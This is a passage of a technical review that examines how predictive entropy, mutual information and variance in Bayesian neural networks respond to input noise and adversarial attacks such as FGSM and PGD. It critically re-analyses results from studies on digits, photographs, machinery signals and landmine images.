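For the same $v$, moving the mean probability from 0.99 to 0.5 multiplies mutual information by 25 and variance by more than 600. An increase in either measure under noise is therefore weak evidence that the sampled networks disagree more about the input. The noise may only have moved the mean probability closer to 0.5, where the same disagreement has more effect on the probabilities.

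Noise is as likely to raise the log-odds as to lower them, but the effects on entropy do not cancel. At log-odds of 4, the entropy is 0.090 nats. Lowering the log-odds by 3 raises the entropy to 0.582, while raising them by 3 reduces it to 0.007, so the average is 0.295. At log-odds of zero, a shift of 3 in either direction lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.191. Noise makes confident predictions less certain on average and undecided ones more certain. Most clean test images in a benchmark such as MNIST get confident predictions, so average entropy should rise under moderate noise for almost any classifier, Bayesian or not. That rise alone does not show that entropy can distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones.

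### Noise and attack at equal size

Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison of attack and noise on a linear unit carries over to the log-odds, with the gradient in place of the weights. An attack that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ shifts the log-odds by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, and noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ typically shifts them by $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. If the $d$ entries of the gradient behave like independent Gaussian draws, their average magnitude is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times their standard deviation, so the ratio of the two shifts is

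$$\frac{\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|}{\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt d \approx 0.8\sqrt d .$$

This ratio is about 22 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. The figure of 28 for Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit is higher because it assumes weights of equal magnitude, which maximise the ratio. The ratio is lower when the gradient is concentrated on few pixels, falling to 8 if only 100 pixels matter. To match the effect of an attack with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is more than the whole brightness range.

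The multiplier applies mainly to the samples' shared movement. The attacker follows the signs of the average gradient, so all the contributions to the average shift add up. If the differences between the individual gradients are unrelated to those signs, their contributions still largely cancel, as they do under noise. In that case, to first order, an attack moves the mean prediction much further than noise of the same size but creates about the same amount of disagreement between samples.

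Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, derived the gradient that an attacker on the averaged prediction should follow. It is a weighted mean of the samples' own loss gradients:

$$\nabla_x L(\bar p) = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,\nabla_x L(p_t)}{\sum_t p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is again the probability of the true class. For the earlier example of three draws at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the weights are 49.7%, 49.7% and 0.5%, so the draw that is already wrong barely counts.

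The size of the shift also determines how easily entropy identifies the resulting errors. Suppose the true class has log-odds of 4 on every image, and noise shifts the log-odds with a standard deviation of 2. If all posterior samples move together, about 2.3% of predictions become wrong. The wrong predictions cross the decision boundary by only 0.75 on average, which corresponds to a probability of 68% for the wrong class and an entropy of 0.63 nats, close to the maximum. Entropy would then separate errors from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.96. Mutual information would be zero on every image, so it could not rank them.

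If the linear approximation held over such a distance, an attack of the same size per pixel would lower the log-odds by about 45 on an MNIST-sized image, making every prediction wrong with almost complete confidence. Strong noise has a similar but weaker effect. With four times as much noise, 31% of the predictions are wrong and the AUROC falls to about 0.66, because many errors are now far past the decision boundary. On this simple model, entropy detects errors well under light noise but poorly under heavy noise.

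### Gaussian noise on handwritten digits

Rawat and colleagues ran one of the early experiments that recorded both entropy and mutual information under noise. They trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST. Two used variational inference, one with independent weights and one with correlated weights. The third used probabilistic backpropagation, which updates a normal distribution for each weight as the training data come in, and the fourth used Monte Carlo dropout. They averaged each prediction over 100 posterior samples. They also recorded the variation ratio, which is the fraction of samples whose predicted class differs from the most common one.

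When Rawat and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images, accuracy fell gradually, with a significant drop once the standard deviation reached 0.5 and the distortion was plainly visible. Mutual information, variance and predictive entropy all rose with the noise. They also rose under FGSM attacks, which reduced accuracy much faster for most of the networks. The researchers concluded that Bayesian networks treat attacked images much like noisy ones, as inputs far from the training data, and that the three measures could help detect attacks.

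This resemblance is a drawback for selective prediction. If noisy and attacked images get similar uncertainty scores but the network answers more of the noisy ones correctly, a threshold low enough to reject most wrong answers on attacked images also rejects many correct answers on noisy ones. Rawat and colleagues plotted averages and distributions for whole sets of images and did not measure whether wrong answers got higher scores than right ones within a set.

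The attack in their closest comparison was also far from typical. They compared noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 with FGSM images made to fool a separate, ordinary network with a budget of 0.5. They found that such images easily fool Bayesian networks too. But a budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn any image uniform grey, so the attacked digits differed visibly from the training data. The result may not hold for a strong attack that targets the Bayesian network itself within a small budget.

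Rawat and colleagues also tested the networks on images that contained no digit, and the measures were less dependable. Images of uniform random pixels produced low confidence and high uncertainty. But the network trained by probabilistic backpropagation was highly confident about two other kinds of noise, whose pixel values had the same average statistics as MNIST. The dropout network gave high class probabilities for one of them, in which neighbouring pixels also varied together as they do in real digits. A meaningless input can therefore go undetected if its statistics resemble those of the training data.

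### Noisy machinery signals

Whether predictive entropy can detect noise depends heavily on how strong the noise is. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) found this with vibration signals from motor bearings in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*. Each signal was a burst of 512 sensor readings that lasted about 43 milliseconds, and their networks sorted the signals into one healthy condition and five kinds of fault. The researchers added noise to a fifth of the test signals and flagged every signal whose predictive entropy would have been an outlier among clean validation signals.

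Strong noise had about three times the signal's power, medium noise the same power and slight noise about a third. The table gives the percentage of signals flagged under Gaussian noise.

| Model | Strong noise | Medium noise | Slight noise | Clean signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.5% | 48.5% | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| Bayesian neural network | 73.9% | 47.4% | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Ensemble of four identical designs | 78.9% | 72.9% | 66.1% | 19.1% |
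| Ensemble of two designs, two networks each | 90.1% | 83.7% | 52.1% | 9.8% |

Three other types of noise gave the same general pattern. For example, the Bayesian network flagged 82.8% of signals with strong noise from a Weibull distribution, which is asymmetric, but only 22.5% of those with slight Weibull noise.

The gradient account may partly explain the ensembles' lead. In the dropout and Bayesian models, only layers near the output were random, so the fixed earlier layers passed the same distorted features to every sample. Each ensemble member had its own early layers, so the noise could affect each member's features differently. The comparison does not isolate this cause, however, because the architectures differed in other ways and predictive entropy also rises when all the samples move together.

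These percentages measure noise detection, and Jalayer and colleagues did not report how often the networks diagnosed the noisy signals correctly. When a network missed a noisy signal, it may have made a dangerous misdiagnosis, or it may have diagnosed the signal correctly and needed no warning. A network that tolerates slight noise well would score badly on this test.

### Corrupted photographs

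The standard benchmark for degraded images is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test set at five levels of severity. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) describes four families of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), with 10,000 images and their original labels for each combination of type and severity. Researchers often average over all 19 types at each severity, which combines the effects of random noise with those of systematic changes such as fog and lower contrast.

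Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, reported results for Gaussian noise separately at severities 1, 3 and 5. They compared Monte Carlo dropout and a five-member deep ensemble with their own method, in which each unit of a single network switches at random between two activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. Average confidence therefore cannot exceed overall accuracy by more than this error, which gives the upper limits in the table.

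| Noise severity | Ensemble: accuracy | Ensemble: confidence at most | Dropout: accuracy | Dropout: confidence at most | Switching: accuracy | Switching: confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 96% | 93.5% | 95% | 94.6% | 95% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 89% | 83.0% | 84% | 84.0% | 88% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 71% | 43.9% | 62% | 43.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 42% | 17.2% | 44% | 17.0% | 33% |

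By the same reasoning, the ensemble's average confidence was at least 94% on clean images and 42% or less under the heaviest noise, so an uncertainty score based on the maximum softmax probability rose substantially. However, at severity 5 the average log loss was 4.01 for the ensemble, 3.55 for dropout and 2.98 for the switching network, all worse than the 2.30 that results from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every image.

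Calibration does not show whether the network was still more uncertain about its errors than about its correct answers. A network that was 43% confident in every answer at severity 3 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not distinguish errors from correct answers. An overconfident network can still be less confident in every error than in any correct answer. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues did not report an AUROC for detecting errors, or any result for mutual information, on the noisy images.

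Two other methods in the comparison gave implausible results. A Laplace approximation and a method that averages predictions over altered copies of the image both scored about 94% on clean photographs, but under 30% at the mildest noise level. Both start from an ordinary trained network, as the ensemble does, yet the ensemble kept 85% accuracy. Averaging five networks is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points, so the evaluation may be faulty. The figures also don't include repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the small differences between the other three methods are reliable.

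### Which kind of uncertainty noise raises

*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) repeats the common convention that measurement noise in the inputs causes aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs cause epistemic uncertainty. A noisy input can also be unfamiliar, and two experiments from 2026 had opposite results on which kind of uncertainty increases.

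In *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026) found that the increase in uncertainty from input noise was almost entirely aleatoric. Their Bayesian network estimates oil temperature inside an electrical transformer at a floating solar plant, and its training penalises solutions that violate the heat diffusion equation. For each posterior sample, the network outputs a mean temperature and a variance. The average of those variances is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty. When Ramirez and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 2%, 4% and 6% of each signal's maximum to the temperature and load measurements, aleatoric uncertainty grew at each step while epistemic uncertainty stayed fairly stable.

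Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, found a consistent rise in epistemic uncertainty instead. Visual grounding means finding the object in an image that a phrase refers to. Their method estimates whether another model's answer is correct by looking up similar cases in a labelled collection, and it counts a shortage of similar cases as epistemic uncertainty. It does not use a Bayesian neural network. Epistemic uncertainty rose when they added Gaussian noise to the images, blacked out parts of them, inserted typing errors in the phrases, or reworded the phrases with unusual vocabulary.

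The results might conflict because of whether similar noise was already in the data used for training or comparison. The transformer network takes only position and time as inputs, so noisy measurements could affect it only through training. A network trained on scattered measurements can learn to output a larger variance, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The grounding method compared distorted inputs with a collection that did not contain the same distortions, so the noise made the inputs look unfamiliar.

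The second half of this account follows almost directly from how the grounding method works. The method compares each stored case with the input in three ways, two of which involve the image, and multiplies the case's weight by $e^{-10d}$ for each comparison, where $d$ is the distance. If noise adds 0.1 to both image distances, the weight drops by 86%. Suppose this reduces the effective number of similar cases from 20 to 2.7, with correct and incorrect answers equally common among them. In a simplified version of the method with a single estimated success rate, epistemic variance rises from 0.011 to 0.053, and aleatoric variance falls from 0.239 to 0.197 because the two add up to 0.25.

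Rawat and colleagues' result also fits the explanation, because their networks trained on MNIST digits without added noise, and mutual information rose when the test inputs were noisy. But the three studies use different models, tasks and definitions of uncertainty, so they are a weak test of the explanation. A better test would be to train the same network once on clean inputs and once on noisy ones, and compare expected entropy and mutual information on the same noisy test set.

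On the measurements without added noise, Ramirez and colleagues showed that epistemic uncertainty, a measure of disagreement, followed the prediction error across the transformer at 6 and 25 hours into the data. This pattern was not visible in total uncertainty, because the aleatoric part ranged from about 0.10 to 1.4 and the epistemic part only from 0.001 to 0.016. Ramirez and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with added noise, so the epistemic part's stability under noise could mean that the predictions remained sound or that the measure missed new errors. The split between the two parts also depended on the inference method, with a dropout version of the model giving epistemic values of 0.2 to 1.8 on the same data.

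In the grounding experiment, input noise raised epistemic uncertainty but made the uncertainty estimates less useful. Zhang and colleagues kept the grounding model's predictions from clean inputs and added noise only when estimating uncertainty. As the noise increased, the performance gain from using the estimates shrank, because the noise had damaged the information that the method needed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

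Noise that is present in training can also raise disagreement measures such as sample variance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) studied networks that predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. In one simulated dataset they swapped the labels of half the training examples between two proteins, which makes those two classes ambiguous however much data there is. Their Bayesian networks still marked the two classes as uncertain, using scores based on the spread of the sampled predictions. This is probably due to the slope of the softmax, because conflicting labels pull the mean probabilities towards one half, where even a small difference between the samples' log-odds produces a large variance.

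## What an attack on the predicted label does to each measure

A label attack is designed only to make the predicted class wrong, but it also changes how confident the sampled predictions are and how much they differ. Mutual information, variance and predictive entropy all rise as the attack moves an input towards the decision boundary, where two classes are equally probable, and fall once the input is well past it. Whether a measure can be used to detect the attacked input therefore depends on how close to the boundary the input ends up.

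### Three posterior samples under attack

Suppose a two-class network has three posterior samples that each give the true class log-odds of 3 on a clean image (a probability of 95%). An attacker moves the image a distance $t$ in a fixed direction, which changes each sample's log-odds to $3 - at$, where the sensitivity $a$ is 1, 1.5 or 2 depending on the sample.

| $t$ | Log-odds | Mean probability of the true class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Sample variance | Variance of the log-odds |
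|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.074 | 0.0356 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0, −1.5, −3 | 0.243 | 0.555 | 0.102 | 0.0360 | 1.50 |
| 4 | −1, −3, −5 | 0.108 | 0.342 | 0.071 | 0.0133 | 2.67 |
| 8 | −5, −9, −13 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 10.67 |

The prediction flips at $t = 2$, where predictive entropy peaks. Mutual information peaks slightly later, at about $t = 2.8$. The approximation used earlier for noise, $I \approx \frac12\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,v$, where $v$ is the variance of the log-odds, shows why. At the boundary, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is at its maximum and barely changing, while $v$ is still growing in proportion to $t^2$. At larger $t$, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth of $v$. At $t = 8$ the log-odds are further apart than at any smaller $t$, but all three samples give the true class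 a probability below 0.01, so their probabilities barely differ and both mutual information and sample variance are close to zero.

Beyond about $t = 4.9$, predictive entropy is lower than on the clean image. A system that rejects the highest-entropy inputs first would then reject the clean image before the attacked one.

Mutual information could in principle stay above its clean value for longer than predictive entropy does. If the clean log-odds were 2.8, 3 and 3.2 instead of identical, the clean image would have a mutual information of 0.0006, still below the roughly 0.002 at $t = 8$. But this depends on one sample being twice as sensitive as another. With sensitivities of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, predictive entropy would follow nearly the same curve, while mutual information would peak at only about 0.005 and end far below its clean value.

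### Why repeated steps go past the boundary

An attacker who stopped as soon as the label flipped would leave the image where the measures are near their peaks. PGD instead keeps maximising the loss $-\log \bar p$, which is 0.69 at the boundary, 2.2 at $t = 4$ and 6.1 at $t = 8$. For a single sample, the loss changes with the log-odds at a rate of $1-p$, which is 0.05 on the clean image, 0.5 at the boundary and nearly 1 beyond it, so the same change in log-odds adds more loss after the label flips than before. PGD therefore produces a confident error, although its objective does not target uncertainty.

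Attacking the averaged prediction also tends to remove disagreement. In the gradient that Rawat and colleagues derived, each sample's weight is its share of the total probability given to the true class. At $t = 4$ the three weights are 83%, 15% and 2%. An attacker who recalculates the direction at this point will focus on the sample that gives the true class the highest probability, and making that sample agree with the others removes much of the remaining spread.

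Because FGSM takes only one step, it usually makes less progress than PGD with the same budget and often ends near a decision boundary, where uncertainty is high.

This is only a tendency, because on a nearly linear network a single step can go as far as many steps. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) reports that on a five-class version of CIFAR-10, networks other than the one it proposes stayed overconfident in their wrong predictions under FGSM. Monte Carlo dropout was one of the methods it compared.

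Early results on digits were more encouraging. In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017), the predictive entropy of dropout networks distinguished test images from images altered to cause a misclassification of any kind. A second, iterated attack was aimed at making the networks predict a zero. It changed the images gradually, and by the time the networks were confident, the images looked like zeros. A confident "0" is hardly an error on such an image, so the experiment does not show how entropy behaves when the perturbation is small enough to leave the original digit recognisable.

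### Four inference methods under standard attacks

Feng and colleagues tested whether predictive entropy identifies attacked images when the attacker knows the whole network and can sample from its posterior. They compared HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, which are too large for HMC. Each test set was half clean and half perturbed. The system averaged predictions over 100 posterior samples and rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy first.

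The perturbations included FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack budget. Feng and colleagues also designed an attack called PGD+, which first runs the 40 PGD steps against the label and then takes another 40 to reduce predictive entropy, staying within the budget around the original image. The attacker does not need the true label, because the first stage uses the network's own prediction instead.

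The order of the stages matters because the second can make the error more confident only after the first has moved the image across the boundary. In the three-sample example, reducing entropy from $t = 1$ would move the image back towards the correct answer, whereas reducing it from $t = 3$ would move it deeper into the wrong class. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, call PGD+ a heuristic, but Feng and colleagues found it stronger than 80-step attacks on either the label alone or a weighted sum of the two objectives.

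The table gives average selective accuracy (ASA) in percent. The random-rejection column is the mean of each network's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on FGSM images, which is the ASA expected from rejecting FGSM test images at random.

| Dataset | Inference method | Noise | FGSM, random rejection | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.95 | 60.4 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
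| MNIST | Dropout | 99.97 | 54.8 | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Mean-field variational | 99.98 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space variational | 98.84 | 70.6 | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 98.76 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 99.07 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field variational | 98.86 | 53.3 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
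| FashionMNIST | Function-space variational | 97.93 | 58.3 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 99.35 | 60.3 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field variational | 99.36 | 66.0 | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational | 99.04 | 68.7 | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The noise results provide little evidence about detection. The networks classified nearly all the noisy images correctly, so the ASA would have been high under almost any order of rejection.

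Under FGSM, every network beat random rejection by 9 to 29 percentage points. Predictive entropy was a useful warning sign under this attack, even though the networks misclassified most of the attacked images.

PGD reversed the ranking for most of the networks. Random rejection would give an ASA of 49% to 50% under PGD, but no networks except the HMC ones scored above 39%. Several results are close to the floor of about 15%, the score a completely reversed ranking would give. An attacker who targets only the predicted label can therefore disable entropy-based rejection as a side effect.

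PGD+ usually reduced the ASA further than PGD did. The largest drop was for function-space inference on MNIST, from 38.8% to 17.5%. The second stage made little difference where PGD alone had already brought the ASA close to its minimum. The dropout network's ASA on MNIST was slightly higher under PGD+ than under PGD, but the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

HMC on MNIST is the exception. Its ASA stayed above chance, at 63.2% under PGD and 60.2% under PGD+, although the network classified only 0.6% of the PGD images correctly. Its entropy therefore still carried some information about which answers were wrong. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' statement that all the methods fail, "coming quite close to the idealized minimum". The result did not carry over to FashionMNIST, where the HMC network fell slightly below chance under PGD and clearly below it under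 PGD+. There is also some doubt about the MNIST network itself, because the training description gives an accuracy of around 96% from 10,000 images, whereas the results list 99.3%.

Feng and colleagues used only predictive entropy, not mutual information or sample variance, for both rejection and PGD+, because they had found no advantage for mutual information when they re-examined an earlier study. As the three-sample example shows, mutual information could still rank attacked images against clean ones differently than predictive entropy does.

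Feng and colleagues used only the standard budgets in the detection tests, which are large enough for PGD to defeat an ordinary network almost completely. A smaller budget would leave more images near the boundary, where they should be easier to flag. They suggest varying the attack's strength in future work.

### When there are several wrong classes

With more than two classes, an attacked image can also keep its high entropy if the samples predict different wrong classes, because a label attack lowers the probability of the true class without specifying which class should replace it. Suppose the image is a 5, but after the attack two of three samples assign probability 1 to 3 and the third assigns probability 1 to 8. The true class then has zero probability, yet predictive entropy and mutual information are both 0.637 nats.

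Something like this probably happened under FGSM. For the dropout network on MNIST, Feng and colleagues report a log loss of 1.70 per retained image and an error rate of 16.7% among retained images, both averaged over rejection rates. If nearly all the loss came from the errors, each error contributed about 10 nats, meaning the network gave the true class a probability below one in ten thousand. In a two-class problem, a probability that low would make the entropy almost zero. But the network still gave most of the attacked digits higher entropy than the clean ones, so the remaining probability must often have been divided among several wrong classes, with the images far past the true class but still near a boundary between wrong ones.

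When wrong classes compete for probability, PGD tends to make one dominate. For one sample, the gradient of the loss with respect to each wrong class's logit equals the probability of that class. The most probable wrong class therefore gets the largest push at the next step, and after 40 steps it usually has nearly all the probability. FGSM uses only the probabilities on the clean image, so it cannot reinforce a lead that develops later.

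### Attacking one member of an ensemble

The difference between one-step and multi-step attacks also appears in deep ensembles. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on four datasets of small photographs. They attacked a single network with a budget of 8/255 and kept only the images that it classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's prediction, but PGD lowered it, as expected from the example.

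The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction rose under both attacks, though only slightly under PGD. The attacker targeted only one of the ten members, so this doesn't necessarily mean that a Bayesian average resists PGD. Suppose PGD makes that member certain of a wrong class while the other nine still give the right class a probability of 95%. The ensemble still gives the right answer. The attacked member's entropy falls from 0.191 to zero, but the entropy of the average rises from 0.191 to 0.410, and mutual information rises from zero to 0.238.

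In the actual experiment, measures of disagreement were the best detectors of PGD images, and predictive entropy was among the best for FGSM. Schweighofer and colleagues expected an attack on the averaged prediction to give relatively similar results, since adversarial images often transfer between networks of similar design. Feng and colleagues' results make that doubtful. They attacked the averaged prediction, and PGD lowered predictive entropy below its level on clean images for most of their networks. But none of those networks was a deep ensemble, so the two experiments do not directly conflict.

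### The landmine study

Some researchers have found the opposite, that a stronger attack produces more uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to sort simulated images into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the outputs over 100 forward passes with a dropout rate of 0.1. The network classified all the clean test images correctly.

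On a clean image of a grenade, the variance was 0.222. PGD made the network classify the grenade as a landmine and raised the variance to 2.454 at a budget of 0.02 and 5.614 at a budget of 0.03. FGSM made the network classify it as a projectile and raised the variance much less, to between 0.278 and 0.555 for budgets from 0.001 to 0.05. Lekhak and colleagues concluded that the variance indicates when the network's predictions are unreliable and that the effect is more pronounced under PGD.

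But the reported values are probably variances of the logits, which have no upper limit. They cannot all be variances of probabilities, because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, and the summed variance of four class probabilities is at most 0.75. In the three-sample example, the variance of the log-odds grows without limit while sample variance, mutual information and predictive entropy all shrink to zero. If the same happened here, the study does not contradict Feng and colleagues.

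The position of the dropout layer makes this more likely. It came just before the final layer, so all the passes shared the same features and differed only in which of them dropout removed. With dropout rate $r$, features $h_i$ and final-layer weights $w_{ki}$, the variance of the logit $z_k$ under the usual scaling is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i w_{ki}^2\,h_i^2 .$$

An attack that made every feature five times larger would multiply this variance by 25, which is about the increase from 0.222 to 5.614. It would also make the gaps between the logits roughly five times larger, and so make the predicted probabilities more extreme. A model can therefore be very confident in a wrong prediction even when its logit variance is high. Lekhak and colleagues did not report the predicted probabilities, which would show whether this happened in their experiment.

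The study gives little evidence that logit variance would work as a score in its own right. All the attack results come from one image. Clean images that the network classifies confidently may also have large features, and finding a useful threshold would require many of them. One noisy training image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.839, higher than any of the FGSM values, so a threshold low enough to catch the FGSM images would have rejected this correct answer too. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and accept that variance may not rise under every attack.

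*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) also claims that dropout uncertainty rises sharply under attack for a classifier of facial attributes, and calls it a reliable signal. However, its results table lists the change only as "Sharp rise", with no number. This is too little evidence to weigh against Feng and colleagues' results, which cover thousands of images and compare attacked inputs directly with clean ones.

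### Larger models

Recent tests on larger models have not repeated Feng and colleagues' design. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, added two Bayesian layers to a pretrained vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They drew 50 posterior samples and used the standard deviation of the class probabilities as the uncertainty score. Their datasets were brain scans, tissue samples and two sets of industrial defect images.

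They report that the model is robust under noise, FGSM and PGD. However, they made the adversarial images to fool a separate ResNet-50, so the attacks never used the gradients of the transformer or its Bayesian layers. PGD images made for another network may move the tested model only partway to a confident error, where high uncertainty would be expected. The design also limits what disagreement between posterior samples can reveal, because the transformer's weights are fixed and an attack on the transformer would give every sample the same misleading features.

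In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that even direct attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 often made CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text, less uncertain than on the clean images. CLIP has one fixed set of weights, so this result is about the confidence of a single prediction, not disagreement between posterior samples.

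## Direct comparisons of the measures as attack detectors

A strong label attack can push predictive entropy below its level on clean images, so a detector that flags high entropy may miss the attack. Several researchers have therefore proposed using mutual information instead, based on an argument about where attacked images lie among all possible images.

### The off-manifold argument

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and nearly every combination of those values looks like static. Many researchers assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions. A small step along this surface changes something meaningful, such as the tilt of a dog's head. An attacker's pixel changes have no such meaning, so attacked images should lie off the manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) adopt this as a working assumption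 in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*.

The next premise is that posterior samples disagree off the manifold. The training data constrain a network only where there are training images, so two sets of weights that fit those images equally well can extrapolate differently elsewhere. This disagreement raises mutual information, variance and predictive entropy.

The case for preferring mutual information depends on a further premise, that entropy is also high for ambiguous natural images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The samples all give this digit similarly uncertain predictions, so its mutual information is low. Smith and Gal conclude that a detector based on entropy will raise false alarms on such images, while one based on mutual information will not.

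The first two premises may not hold. Feinman and colleagues describe an attacked image that lies close to the training images of the wrong class and far from the decision boundary, which they accept would be very difficult to detect. PGD pushes images towards such a position. The sampled networks may also extrapolate in the same wrong direction, since they share their training data and usually their architecture. Wherever the image lies, if the networks are all confident in the same class, predictive entropy is low, and mutual information cannot exceed it.

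### Blended digits

Smith and Gal tested the premise about ambiguous images on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. The first method averages the pixels, which gives two faint, overlapping digits that nobody would write. Smith and Gal treated these images as lying off the manifold. The second method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and can rebuild an image from any code. Averaging two codes and decoding the result gives a plausible digit that is ambiguous between the two classes, which they treated as lying on the manifold.

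Predictive entropy rose wherever the class was ambiguous, both along the path of decoded digits and along the path of pixel averages. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the first path but peaked clearly along the second. The same difference appeared at the midpoints between 3,000 random pairs of digits.

This is good evidence that entropy does not separate ambiguous images from strange ones. It also shows that predictions vary across dropout samples for one kind of off-manifold image. But a pixel average is a poor substitute for an attacked image, because it has not been optimised to produce a wrong answer.

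A map that Smith and Gal drew of all the codes is less favourable to mutual information. In large regions far from any training digit, entropy was high and mutual information was low. The dropout samples agreed that they could not classify these images, so a detector based on mutual information would miss strange inputs that entropy would catch. (In other regions the network was confident about nonsense, and neither measure would help.)

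The false-alarm problem also occurs without artificial blends of this sort. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) reports that the entropy of ordinary networks cannot efficiently separate DirtyMNIST, a version of MNIST with ambiguous digits, from the pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST. The problem matters more for detectors that receive more ambiguous images in use.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal then compared the measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a two-class layer, and trained only the new layers. They ran each image through the network 20 times. The detector had to distinguish attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise.

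The comparison covers three attacks, with budgets of 5 and 10 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The one-step attack is FGSM. The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without the random starting point, and the momentum method is a variant that also carries over gradients from earlier steps. All scores in the table are AUROCs for the dropout network.

| Attack and budget | Labels changed | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only |
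|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, 5 | 90.0% | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| Iterative, 10 | 91.7% | 0.069 | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| Momentum, 5 | 91.7% | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.669 |
| Momentum, 10 | 90.7% | 0.053 | 0.661 | 0.665 |
| One-step, 5 | 56.3% | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.497 |
| One-step, 10 | 54.7% | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.491 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information gave a useful score. They suggested that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, which would give entropy a high false-alarm rate. They also suggested that the network's predictions were more confident for attacked images than for natural ones.

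The last column weakens the case for mutual information under the one-step attack. Once Smith and Gal removed the attacks that had failed to change the label, the AUROC was no better than chance. If they kept the same clean and noisy images, the failed attacks must have had AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.57. Mutual information therefore detected only attacks that had not changed the label, and detecting those is of no use for selective prediction.

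In Smith and Gal's experiments, each of the six attacks changed the label more often with dropout than without it, which contradicts their statement that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. The iterative attack with a budget of 5 succeeded 90.0% of the time with dropout and 75.7% without it.

### Flagging low entropy instead

An AUROC of 0.07 means that attacked inputs usually had lower entropy than the others. A detector that flagged low entropy would therefore have an AUROC of 0.93, far above the 0.73 for mutual information. On Smith and Gal's figures, flagging low entropy would have beaten mutual information in five of the six tests.

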